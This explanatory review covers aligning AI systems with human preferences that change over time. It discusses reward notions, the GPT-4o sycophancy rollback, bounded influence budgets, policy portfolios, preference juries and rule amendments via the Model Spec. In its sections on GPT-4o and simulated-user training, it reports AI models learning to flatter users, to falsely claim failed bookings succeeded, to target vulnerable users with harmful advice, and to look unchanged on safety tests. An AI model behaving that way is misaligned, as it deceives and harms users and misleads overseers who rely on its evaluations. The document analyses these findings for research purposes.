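| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone | Rules out helpful influence |
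| Myopic reward | Current ones, planning one step ahead | Leave alone | Influence | Misses later harm |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person might come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward gives the assistant the most freedom to manipulate the person. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns 100 because the converted Bob's preferences determine the score, while leaving him alone earns 10. Privileged reward works if the designers choose the right preferences, but it can still favour changing the person. If they choose ambitious Derek's preferences, the assistant will push Derek into poetry.

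Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD err towards inaction. ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) accepts a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it keeps only those that are Pareto-optimal across these versions. No active policy passes for Bob, because sceptical Bob objects to every showing. But if Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck would be worst, ParetoUD lets the assistant encourage either career.

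Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD is nearly trivial because inaction always satisfies it. Inaction does always pass the comparison with itself, but in Taylor's case it fails the second test because both careers beat it. The objection is stronger in practice, since when a system can influence people in many ways, some possible version of them will usually object.

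Current methods resemble several of these notions. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF is close to final reward if we treat each word as a step, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. It is closer to myopic reward if we treat the whole answer as one step. Carroll and colleagues say these matches depend on simplifying assumptions. Their examples are tiny and use invented scores, so they prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often.

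### The same scores in a different story

Another example from Carroll and colleagues has the same scores as Bob's. Diana is lying tired on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at 100 and wants to be nudged even when she is tired.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the recommender to convert Bob. No rule that uses only the scores can allow the first and prevent the second, because the two problems are mathematically identical. The designers could add other information, such as whether the content is true or whether the person asked for help. But they would have to anticipate everything that makes influence acceptable, and people disagree about some cases. Diana, for example, may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

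### Which self should decide?

Philosophers have asked the same question about people's own choices. Carroll and colleagues adapted the case of Derek, the poet, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit discusses a *present-aim theory* of rationality, which says that people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to their later aims. This theory is close to initial reward, and Derek's case is an objection to it because his present aim leads to a life he will dislike. Parfit also discusses a *self-interest theory*, which says that people should do what will be best for them in the long run. But when their values change, they still need to know which values determine what is best.

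L. A. Paul doubts that the usual theory of rational choice can settle such cases. In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines being invited to become a vampire. The vampires all say it is wonderful, but nobody can know what it is like before becoming one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two kinds of change. Tasting durian for the first time teaches people what it tastes like, while becoming a parent can also change what they care about most. *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017) explains Paul's claim that these choices can't be rational by what Paul sees as our culture's standard, which leaves room for a different one.

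Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, replies that a choice raises no difficulty for standard theories when a later experience changes the person who made it. One defense of this view treats the unknown experience as an ordinary risk. A couple could estimate their chance of enjoying parenthood from how other couples have fared. This deals fairly well with not knowing what parenthood is like, but less well with the change in values, because someone may be sure they would enjoy being a parent and still not want to become the kind of person who enjoys it.

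Pettigrew wrote the book *Choosing for Changing Selves* after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. It treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. According to a University of Bristol project description, the person should maximise a weighted average of these selves' utilities, much as a panel of climate scientists might combine its members' estimates of future sea level.

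The result then depends on how much weight each Bob gets. If the two count equally, always showing conspiracy content averages (−100 + 100)/2 = 0 per step, and never showing it averages (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so the system should convert him. Sceptical Bob needs about 65% of the weight to prevent this. We could give conspiracy-theorist Bob less weight because he exists only as a result of manipulation, but we can't use the averaging to identify which selves came about that way. Carroll and colleagues add that reassessing the weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans. They also suggest that Bob's present scores may already reflect how much he cares about his future self, so the average would count this concern twice.

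Pettigrew has also written about *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Under a common test, a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgment. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that this test often goes wrong when the nudge changes people's values, because they may approve only because their values changed. Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew's alternative requires people to approve both before and after the nudge, and they describe the first half of ParetoUD as a generalisation of it. Diana's nudge fails Pettigrew's test if we ask her while she is tired, but it might pass if we asked her the day before, so the result also depends on when we ask.

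### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

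OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the result depends on how they are weighted. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably worsened the shift towards flattery, since users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes increased the flattery, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

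The usual checks missed the problem. OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. Tests before release are unlikely to reveal that approval is a poor measure if they measure the same approval that training rewards.

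This is good evidence that momentary approval can reward behaviour a company doesn't want, but much weaker evidence of an influence incentive. A chatbot can get a thumbs-up by flattering someone without changing what they want, and OpenAI didn't report whether anyone's preferences had changed during those few days. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the ratings contributed.

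In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should penalise advice that people come to regret. But as Bob's case shows, optimising over a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing people until they are satisfied.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when user ratings become the main training target. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small language model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

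Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because the simulated users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted its approval. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such answers, it recognised those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful answers, while giving the others appropriate advice. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

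The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than they had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and most of the tactics exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see. The case closest to changing preferences involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and then gave higher ratings. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot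 can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are.

A system that knows each user well could have more opportunities to influence what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve users' wishes while gradually shifting them towards commercially or politically valuable ones.

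### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limiting how much. Their *bounded influence* rule compares a person's expected preferences under the system with their expected preferences under a baseline policy. It limits the sum of these differences over time to a budget, B, and the difference at any one step to a cap, δ.

Suppose a viewer's taste for long videos, on a scale from 0 to 1, would stay at 0.6 under the baseline. A recommender lowers it by 0.02 a day, so it differs from the baseline by 0.02 on the first day, 0.04 on the second and 0.06 on the third. These daily differences add up to 0.90 after nine days and 1.10 after ten, so the total exceeds a budget of 1 on the tenth day. A cap of 0.15 on the difference on any one day would stop the recommender sooner, on the eighth day, when the difference would reach 0.16.

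Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast the viewer's taste changes, but their formula limits how far it can be from the baseline. The recommender could lower the viewer's taste by 0.14 on the first day and stay within the cap. To limit speed, the rule would also have to compare each day's difference with the previous day's.

Another weakness is that the formula compares averages. If a recommender is equally likely to push someone 0.2 to the left or right on a political scale, the average doesn't move and the measured influence is zero. The same would happen if a company averaged over its users while the recommender was polarising them. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of all the ways a person's preferences could develop.

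Good changes also count against the budget, just as bad ones do. A chatbot that helped someone lose the desire to smoke would use up more of the budget each day the desire stayed away. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and suggest that a tutoring system might use a human tutor as its baseline.

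They combine the budget with four other requirements. One is that the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This would help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since conspiracy content usually makes people's beliefs less accurate and a nudge to exercise need not. Another is that the person must endorse the whole course of events at the end. On its own, this requirement would have the same weakness as final reward, because a converted Bob would endorse his conversion.

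Kanwal and Tran report no experiment, and they do not specify the baseline, the measure of distance or the size of the budget. A company could therefore set a budget so large that it never constrained anything and still claim to follow the rule.

### Measuring acceptable influence

To measure influence, a company needs to know how people's preferences would have developed without the system. It could randomly assign users to its normal recommender or to a baseline, ask both groups the same questions over several months and compare the changes. Random assignment would account for news, ageing and other causes that affect both groups. But people in the baseline group could pick up new preferences from friends in the recommender group, and the comparison would then underestimate the effect.

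The answer depends on the baseline. Unlike a chatbot, which can stay silent, a video feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have compared recommenders with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all. Kanwal and Tran cite a study of the last kind, in which researchers randomly chose people to leave Facebook before the 2018 US elections. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The study measured the effect of Facebook as a whole, so it can't show how much came from the ranking of posts.

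Questions can also change the preferences they measure. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when researchers described its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. Asking both groups the same questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if the system has made one group more sensitive to the wording.

To judge whether a change in people's preferences was acceptable, the company would need more than a perfect measurement of its size. It could check whether users' beliefs had become less accurate and whether users approved of the change both before and after it. It could also ask new users which changes they would welcome. Diana might sign up for nudges to exercise, and Bob might rule out conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions score actions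 and their results but not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest adding scores for those changes. The company would still need a rule for users who later withdraw their consent, as Alice did when she asked for fast food.

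## Methods for changing the objective after deployment

To follow a change in people's preferences, an operator could collect new judgements and retrain the system, but Freedman (2026) warns in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that developers will postpone or skip updates that cost too much. Three approaches try to make later updates cheaper, and each keeps part of the system fixed.

| | What can change | What stays fixed | Cost of a change | Who decides |
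|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among stored policies | The trade-off between known objectives | The objectives and the policies | Very low, after expensive initial training | Whoever picks the policy: a user, the operator or a group of voters |
| Refitting preferences | The people represented and how they weigh shared components | The components | A few comparisons from each new person | Whoever recruits those people and sets the voting rule |
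| Revising written rules | Anything people can put into words | The model, until somebody retrains or re-instructs it | Low for the text, higher for making the model follow it | Usually the developer |

### Storing several policies

In *multi-policy learning*, engineers give each objective its own reward and keep a set of policies to choose from later. Suppose the delivery robot has learned policy A, which hurries and scores (10, 0), policy B, a compromise that scores (6, 6), and policy C, which gives way to everybody and scores (0, 10). If the town's weight on speed falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and later to 0.3, the operator can switch from A to B and then to C without retraining.

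Hayes and colleagues call such a collection a *coverage set* if it contains a best policy for every way people might want to combine the objectives. Here, three policies cover every possible weighting. A fourth policy, D, might score (7, 4). No weighting makes D the best, so designers who expect only weighted sums would discard it. If the town then asked for the fastest policy with a consideration score of at least 4, D would be the right choice, but the robot would no longer have it. Storing policies saves designers from guessing the future weights, but they must still guess what kind of rule people will use.

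In Hayes and colleagues' *review-and-adjust* cycle, the system learns a coverage set of policies, and a person selects one. Before using it, the person reviews the choice and picks a different policy if their preferences have changed. A commuter might choose a cheap route on Monday and a comfortable one on Friday. If the review reveals a missing objective, the designers have to add it and the system has to learn a new set.

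A delivery robot can change policy between trips, but in other settings switching can be expensive even when the policies are ready. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a truck may take a week to build and a submarine more than ten years. A new government may want a different mix of equipment, but cancelling orders costs money, crews need new training and the armed forces may be unbalanced in the meantime.

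### Letting the system review itself

Harland and colleagues propose making the system the reviewer instead of the person. Under their *adaptive alignment*, the system starts with a policy that suits the average user, or one based on information it already has. It might begin with short answers for someone who asks a question aloud. After acting, it observes the person's reaction, such as a facial expression or tone of voice, estimates which objective it has misjudged, and selects another stored policy. It can keep a separate profile for each user.

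One formula they suggest changes the weight on an objective by

α × z × (observed reward − ideal reward) − τ

where z is the strength of the reaction, α sets the size of the adjustment and τ is a threshold. Suppose the robot squeezes past a pedestrian, who flinches. If displeasure counts as negative, z might be −1.5. With an observed consideration score of 4, an ideal of 8, α = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the weight on consideration rises by 0.1 × (−1.5) × (−4) − 0.2 = 0.4. But if speed was already ideal, the formula still lowers its weight by 0.2. Harland and colleagues presumably want the threshold to filter out small adjustments, but as written it changes weights even when nothing is wrong.

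Reactions are also hard to observe and interpret. The pedestrian may have flinched at a passing lorry, and the robot can't see the reaction of someone it delayed two streets away. Harland and colleagues suggest that the system could instead learn by trial and error which adjustments earn good reactions. This could reward flattery, as the thumbs-up ratings probably did with GPT-4o.

The correction also comes too late for the person whose flinch prompted it. Harland and colleagues accept that the system must make a mistake before it receives the signal, and that its next policy will fit the previous interaction. They recommend explaining adjustments to users and making amends for harm. Vamplew and colleagues describe an earlier agent by Harland and others that apologises when it detects displeasure, then selects a new policy. An apology may be enough after rudeness, but not after a robot has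 knocked somebody over. The 2024 proposal includes no experiment, so it is unknown how often such a system would choose the right adjustment.

### Voting on the objective

When one action affects many people, they can choose the objective together. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, simulated a traffic light where two roads cross. When they rewarded the controller only for reducing the number of stops, it left the west–east light green permanently, so drivers on the other road stopped once and stayed there.

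Their alternative trains a separate neural network for each objective, such as few stops or short waits. Every five seconds, the drivers approaching the junction vote for an objective, and the controller uses the votes to weight the networks' scores. Suppose 60% vote for few stops and 40% for short waits. The network for few stops scores leaving the lights alone at 0.6 and switching them at 0.4, while the network for short waits scores these options at 0.05 and 0.95. With proportional weights, switching scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.62 and leaving the lights alone scores 0.38, so the lights change. If the majority's objective gets all the weight, the lights stay as they are.

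Korecki and colleagues report better overall results for speeds, stops and waiting times. Each simulated driver's preference stays the same, but the voters change as cars come and go, so the controller is adapting to new stakeholders. Only drivers on the incoming lanes can vote, so pedestrians waiting to cross and residents who breathe the exhaust would have no say.

### Small sets of language models

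The number of possible trade-offs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights come in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Ten is realistic, since Vamplew and colleagues cite a well-known psychological theory with ten basic values. For a language model, each combination could require a separate training run.

In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) look for a small portfolio of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every weighting of a fixed list of rewards. Their method, PALM, trains another model only when it can't prove that the existing ones are good enough.

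The robot's scores illustrate such a proof. Suppose the engineers have trained only A and C, which each score 10 when their own objective has all the weight. Between any two weights, the best possible score can't rise above the straight line joining the best scores at those weights. At a weight of 0.5 on speed, the best policy could therefore score as much as 10, but A and C score only 5. The engineers train a policy for that weight and obtain B, which scores 6. The best possible score at 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, is then at most 8, halfway between 6 and 10. A already scores 7.5 there, so engineers who accept a 10% shortfall don't need to train another policy.

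In an experiment with four rewards, Kim and colleagues started with 14,911 combinations of weights, trained 11 or 12 models and kept five. Their largest portfolios across four tasks contained three to six models and generally came closer to the best achievable scores than equally large sets with evenly spaced or random weights. Evenly spaced weights can produce models that behave almost identically. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model that weighted two rewards equally gave almost the same answer as one that used only the second reward, while a model with a split of about 70 to 30 gave a clearly different answer.

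The guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the method's two tolerance settings at 0.1 and 0.01, the proven maximum number of models is about 560 for two rewards and about 230,000 for three. Kim and colleagues can limit this growth if each user cares about only a few rewards. They also tested the portfolios built on four rewards against weightings of all 19 rewards in the dataset. Performance fell only moderately, probably because many of the rewards overlap.

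Someone may also want a weighting that falls between those of two stored models. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested two shortcuts: using the model with the nearest weighting, and blending the parameters of the two neighbouring models. They compared both with a model trained directly for the desired weighting. The average difference in helpfulness was similar, at 1.06 points for the nearest model and 1.11 for the blend, but the blend was closer on a measure of harmfulness, differing by 1.18 points compared with 2.32 for the nearest model. The difference from the directly trained model was too small to detect in five of ten comparisons for the blend and two of ten for the nearest model. Each model came from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

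Some objectives don't need an adjustable trade-off. In one dataset with human ratings, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in only 3% of pairs, and training could improve both at every weighting they tried. Letting users choose between these two objectives would therefore be of little use. Helpfulness and brevity, by contrast, favoured different answers in 77% of pairs.

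All these portfolios depend on the original rewards. If people change their minds about which answers are harmful, every model trained with the old harmlessness reward model will reflect the outdated standard, however many weightings the portfolio covers.

### A jury of preference models

Freedman's method updates which people a system represents. Developers first collect comparisons from many people and learn a small number of shared scoring components. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of these components, so a short list of weights describes each person's preferences. When developers later recruit new people, they keep the components and fit only the new people's weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which as few as ten comparisons per person were enough.

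The method also uses personal reward models instead of combining everyone's preferences into one reward. A language model proposes several answers to a request, a jury of these reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The operator can inspect the rankings to see how they produced the result.

Nobody has comparisons from people of the future, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The six components are care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity, taken from a modern questionnaire about morality. Freedman set the typical weights for each century by hand and included a minority or rival group in each. For example, the 16th-century majority gives equality a weight of about −1 and proportionality 0.8, while the 21st-century majority gives them 1.2 and 0.2.

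One candidate answer opposes redistributing wealth because people are entitled to what they earn. It is rated −2 for equality, +2 for proportionality, and zero for the rest. A typical juror from the 16th-century majority scores it (−1) × (−2) + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, and one from the 21st-century majority scores it 1.2 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −2.

Freedman estimated each simulated person's weights from their comparisons. The estimated rewards put pairs of answers in the same order as the true rewards 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the century. Juries of 30 then voted on three questions under four voting rules, one of which was the Borda count. Of the other three, plurality counts first choices, instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the weakest answer and transfers its votes, and Copeland's method counts how many rivals an answer beats head-to-head. The table lists, by number, the answers that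 won most often over 200 random juries.

| Jury | Gender equality | Marriage | Witchcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 20th century | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 21st century | 3 | 9, or 1 under Borda | 9, or 4 under Borda and Copeland |
| Equal numbers from each | 6, or 8 under Borda and Copeland | 4, or 6 under Borda and Copeland | 3 |

On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury chose the 16th century's favourite under plurality and instant-runoff voting, and the 20th century's favourite under the other two rules. The 16th-century jurors' rankings were much more alike than those of the other centuries, so their first choices probably went to one answer while the other jurors split their votes. The 21st century's favourite never won in the mixed jury. An operator could therefore have changed the outcome by changing the voting rule, without any juror changing their mind.

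Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't affect the result, and language models often produce several similar answers. This is a good technical reason, but it doesn't show that the rule treats people with different values fairly. Freedman warns that apparently democratic procedures can hide unrepresentative outcomes if the public has no say in choosing the jury, the questions and the voting rule.

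The experiment mostly shows that the steps work together. Freedman decided how values had changed between the centuries and used the same six components to create the people and to fit their weights. Real people from 1550 might have cared about something the questionnaire leaves out. Freedman plans to use historical polls and surveys in later work.

### How old the jury should be

The mixed jury also shows what can happen if an operator adds jurors but never removes old ones. Freedman suggests a *sliding window*, which keeps only jurors recruited in the last ω periods. Non-stationary DPO gradually reduces the influence of old comparisons, whereas the window drops them all at once.

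Freedman proves a limit on how far such a jury can be from the current population. The measure looks only at the relative sizes of a person's weights, since doubling all of them wouldn't change how that person ranks the answers. The distance is at most

fitting error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

where δ is the most that the population's values move in one period. The last term is the jurors' average age multiplied by the rate of change. With a window of 12 months, for instance, their answers are on average 5.5 months old.

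A longer window includes more jurors, which reduces the sampling error, but it also includes older answers. With six components, Freedman expects the sampling error to shrink roughly with the fifth root of the number of jurors, so halving it would take about 32 times as many. Suppose the operator recruits 100 people a month, values move by at most 0.01 a month, and the sampling error is exactly one divided by the fifth root of the number of jurors. Ignoring fitting error, the best window is then about ten months, which gives a limit of 0.30, compared with 0.40 for one month and 0.39 for forty.

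The operator would have to know δ to do this calculation, and a single shock can make δ large. If values moved by 0.5 in one month, a ten-month window would still contain nine months of jurors from before the change.

### Values outside the components

Suppose the delivery robot's components are speed and consideration, and residents start to object to its cameras. Two versions of the robot are identical except that one films through windows. Every juror gives both versions the same score, whatever weights the operator fits, because neither component measures filming.

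New comparisons could even make things worse. If slow robots film more because they spend longer in each street, residents who object to filming will tend to choose the fast ones. The fitting procedure can only fit these choices by raising those residents' weight on speed. The jury would then favour robots that hurry past pedestrians, even though the residents never asked for that.

Freedman's limit wouldn't reveal the problem because it measures the jury's distance from the best description of people's values that the fixed components allow. That distance could be zero even if the jury ignored the residents' main complaint. The method also reuses questions from the original dataset, and those questions may not mention cameras.

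An operator could check for values that the components miss by asking new questions and testing whether the fitted rewards predict the answers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on questions about filming, the components probably leave something out. The developers then have to collect new data and add a component, which is the work the method was designed to avoid. Stored policies have the same weakness, because a robot may have no policy that protects privacy if its engineers never rewarded it. In-context reward adaptation, which infers a person's preferences from a few example choices, can't help either if its description of the options leaves out the cameras.

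### Amending rules in prose

Written rules make it easy to add a value that nobody foresaw. For example, a company can add the rule "do not film through windows" on the day residents complain. For chatbots, the main example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how it wants its models to behave.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), some of the Model Spec's rules are boundaries that no user or developer can override, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Many others are defaults, so a user who comes to prefer blunt answers can ask for them without OpenAI having to amend the Spec.

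Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from different parts of the company approves the final version. The public can send comments through feedback forms, and OpenAI also draws on published criticism and a consultation process called collective alignment. OpenAI says these comments have led to many changes, but the public doesn't vote on amendments.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several revisions:

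- September 2025: new principles for systems that take actions, including staying within the limits a user has agreed to and disclosing irreversible side effects. This revision also drew on collective alignment.
- October 2025: guidance on responding to signs of delusion or mania, and on avoiding language that encourages isolation or emotional reliance.
- December 2025: the principles for users aged 13 to 17.
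- August 2026: clearer guidance on relationships between chatbots and teenagers and on questions with false premises, and the removal of advice meant for older models.

Most of these changes responded to new abilities, new groups of users or risks to them, and the notes don't attribute any to a shift in public values. Rules can also go out of date because the technology improves, as the last item on the list shows. An earlier rule told models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, but OpenAI says its models now learn this during reinforcement learning.

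Putting a rule into words makes it easier to dispute. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model is supposed to help without first demanding an ethical justification. Many people would disagree with that choice, and they can object to it because it is written down. If the same preference existed only in a reward model's parameters, they might never discover it. OpenAI argues that a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe" would leave the model to settle these disputes, and that greater intelligence doesn't determine which values to put first.

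Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution, which its staff write and the company expects to keep revising. Anthropic also developed *Constitutional AI*, a training method in which, as Harland and colleagues explain, another AI model replaces the human in the training loop. With a model judging outputs against written principles, a developer could amend a principle and generate new comparisons without recruiting new annotators. But if the model misapplied the amendment, those errors would enter the training data too.

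Both companies keep the final decision, although a government can force an amendment through legislation, as California did for parts of the rules on teenagers' chatbots. An individual who dislikes a default has no such power. Freedman's method gives people's preferences a more direct effect on each answer, but the operator still chooses who sits on the jury.

### Do models follow the new rules?

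Amending a written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, doesn't automatically change the model. OpenAI aims to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so it expects some lag. Training can also teach behaviour that conflicts with the rules, fail to cover unusual situations, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. The values a model already has may also be hard to change through retraining, as Bhatia and colleagues found.

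OpenAI has tested several models on examples that cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally do better, though GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly below GPT-5 Thinking. Unlike everyday requests, the test examples cover the rules evenly, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13% failure rate doesn't mean that it breaks a rule in 13% of ordinary conversations.

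These figures provide only indirect evidence about changed rules. OpenAI judged the older models by rules that it had partly rewritten after training them, and it acknowledges that this accounts for some of the improvement. For example, GPT-4o may have lost points for breaking a rule that didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. To measure adaptation, testers could compare models from before and after an amendment on examples of both amended and unchanged rules. A larger improvement on the amended rules would suggest that the newer model had learned the changes in training.

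Outsiders have limited means of checking whether a model follows its spec. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds some evidence about how models behave and some about how companies train and test them, but also significant gaps. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* included early results on adherence in 2025, and newer tests cover more recent models. These results are useful, but independent tests would be more convincing because OpenAI both writes the rules and trains the models.

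### Classifiers that read the rules

Developers can also apply a new rule without retraining the chatbot. They can add it to the instructions the chatbot receives with each conversation, as OpenAI did on the night it began addressing GPT-4o's flattery. Or they can use a separate classifier to check messages against the rule.

An ordinary classifier learns a policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new labels and more training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives the policy in prose, along with the text it has to judge. If a company adds a sentence about romantic role-play with teenagers to its policy, the classifier can apply it to messages the same day. OpenAI has released the model's weights, so other companies can use it with their own policies. Because the classifier itself stays fixed, auditors can test one version of it and record each change to the policy,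 which preserves some of the advantages of a fixed objective.

A classifier of this kind may still fail to understand the new sentence or to give it priority over what it learned in training, like the models that ignored Pitis and colleagues' reversed instructions. A company should therefore test a revised policy on examples whose correct label has changed. On examples whose label is the same under both policies, a classifier that ignored the amendment would still look accurate.

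A large model that reads a long policy for every message also uses more computation than a small classifier trained for one task. A company could use the small classifier for most messages and send only doubtful ones to the larger model. The small classifier would then need to flag messages the new rule might affect, or they would never reach the larger model.

A classifier, like the time limits on teenagers' chatbots, does not change the chatbot's reward. If that reward still favours flattery, a teenager may get refusals instead of useful answers until the company changes the chatbot's instructions or retrains it.
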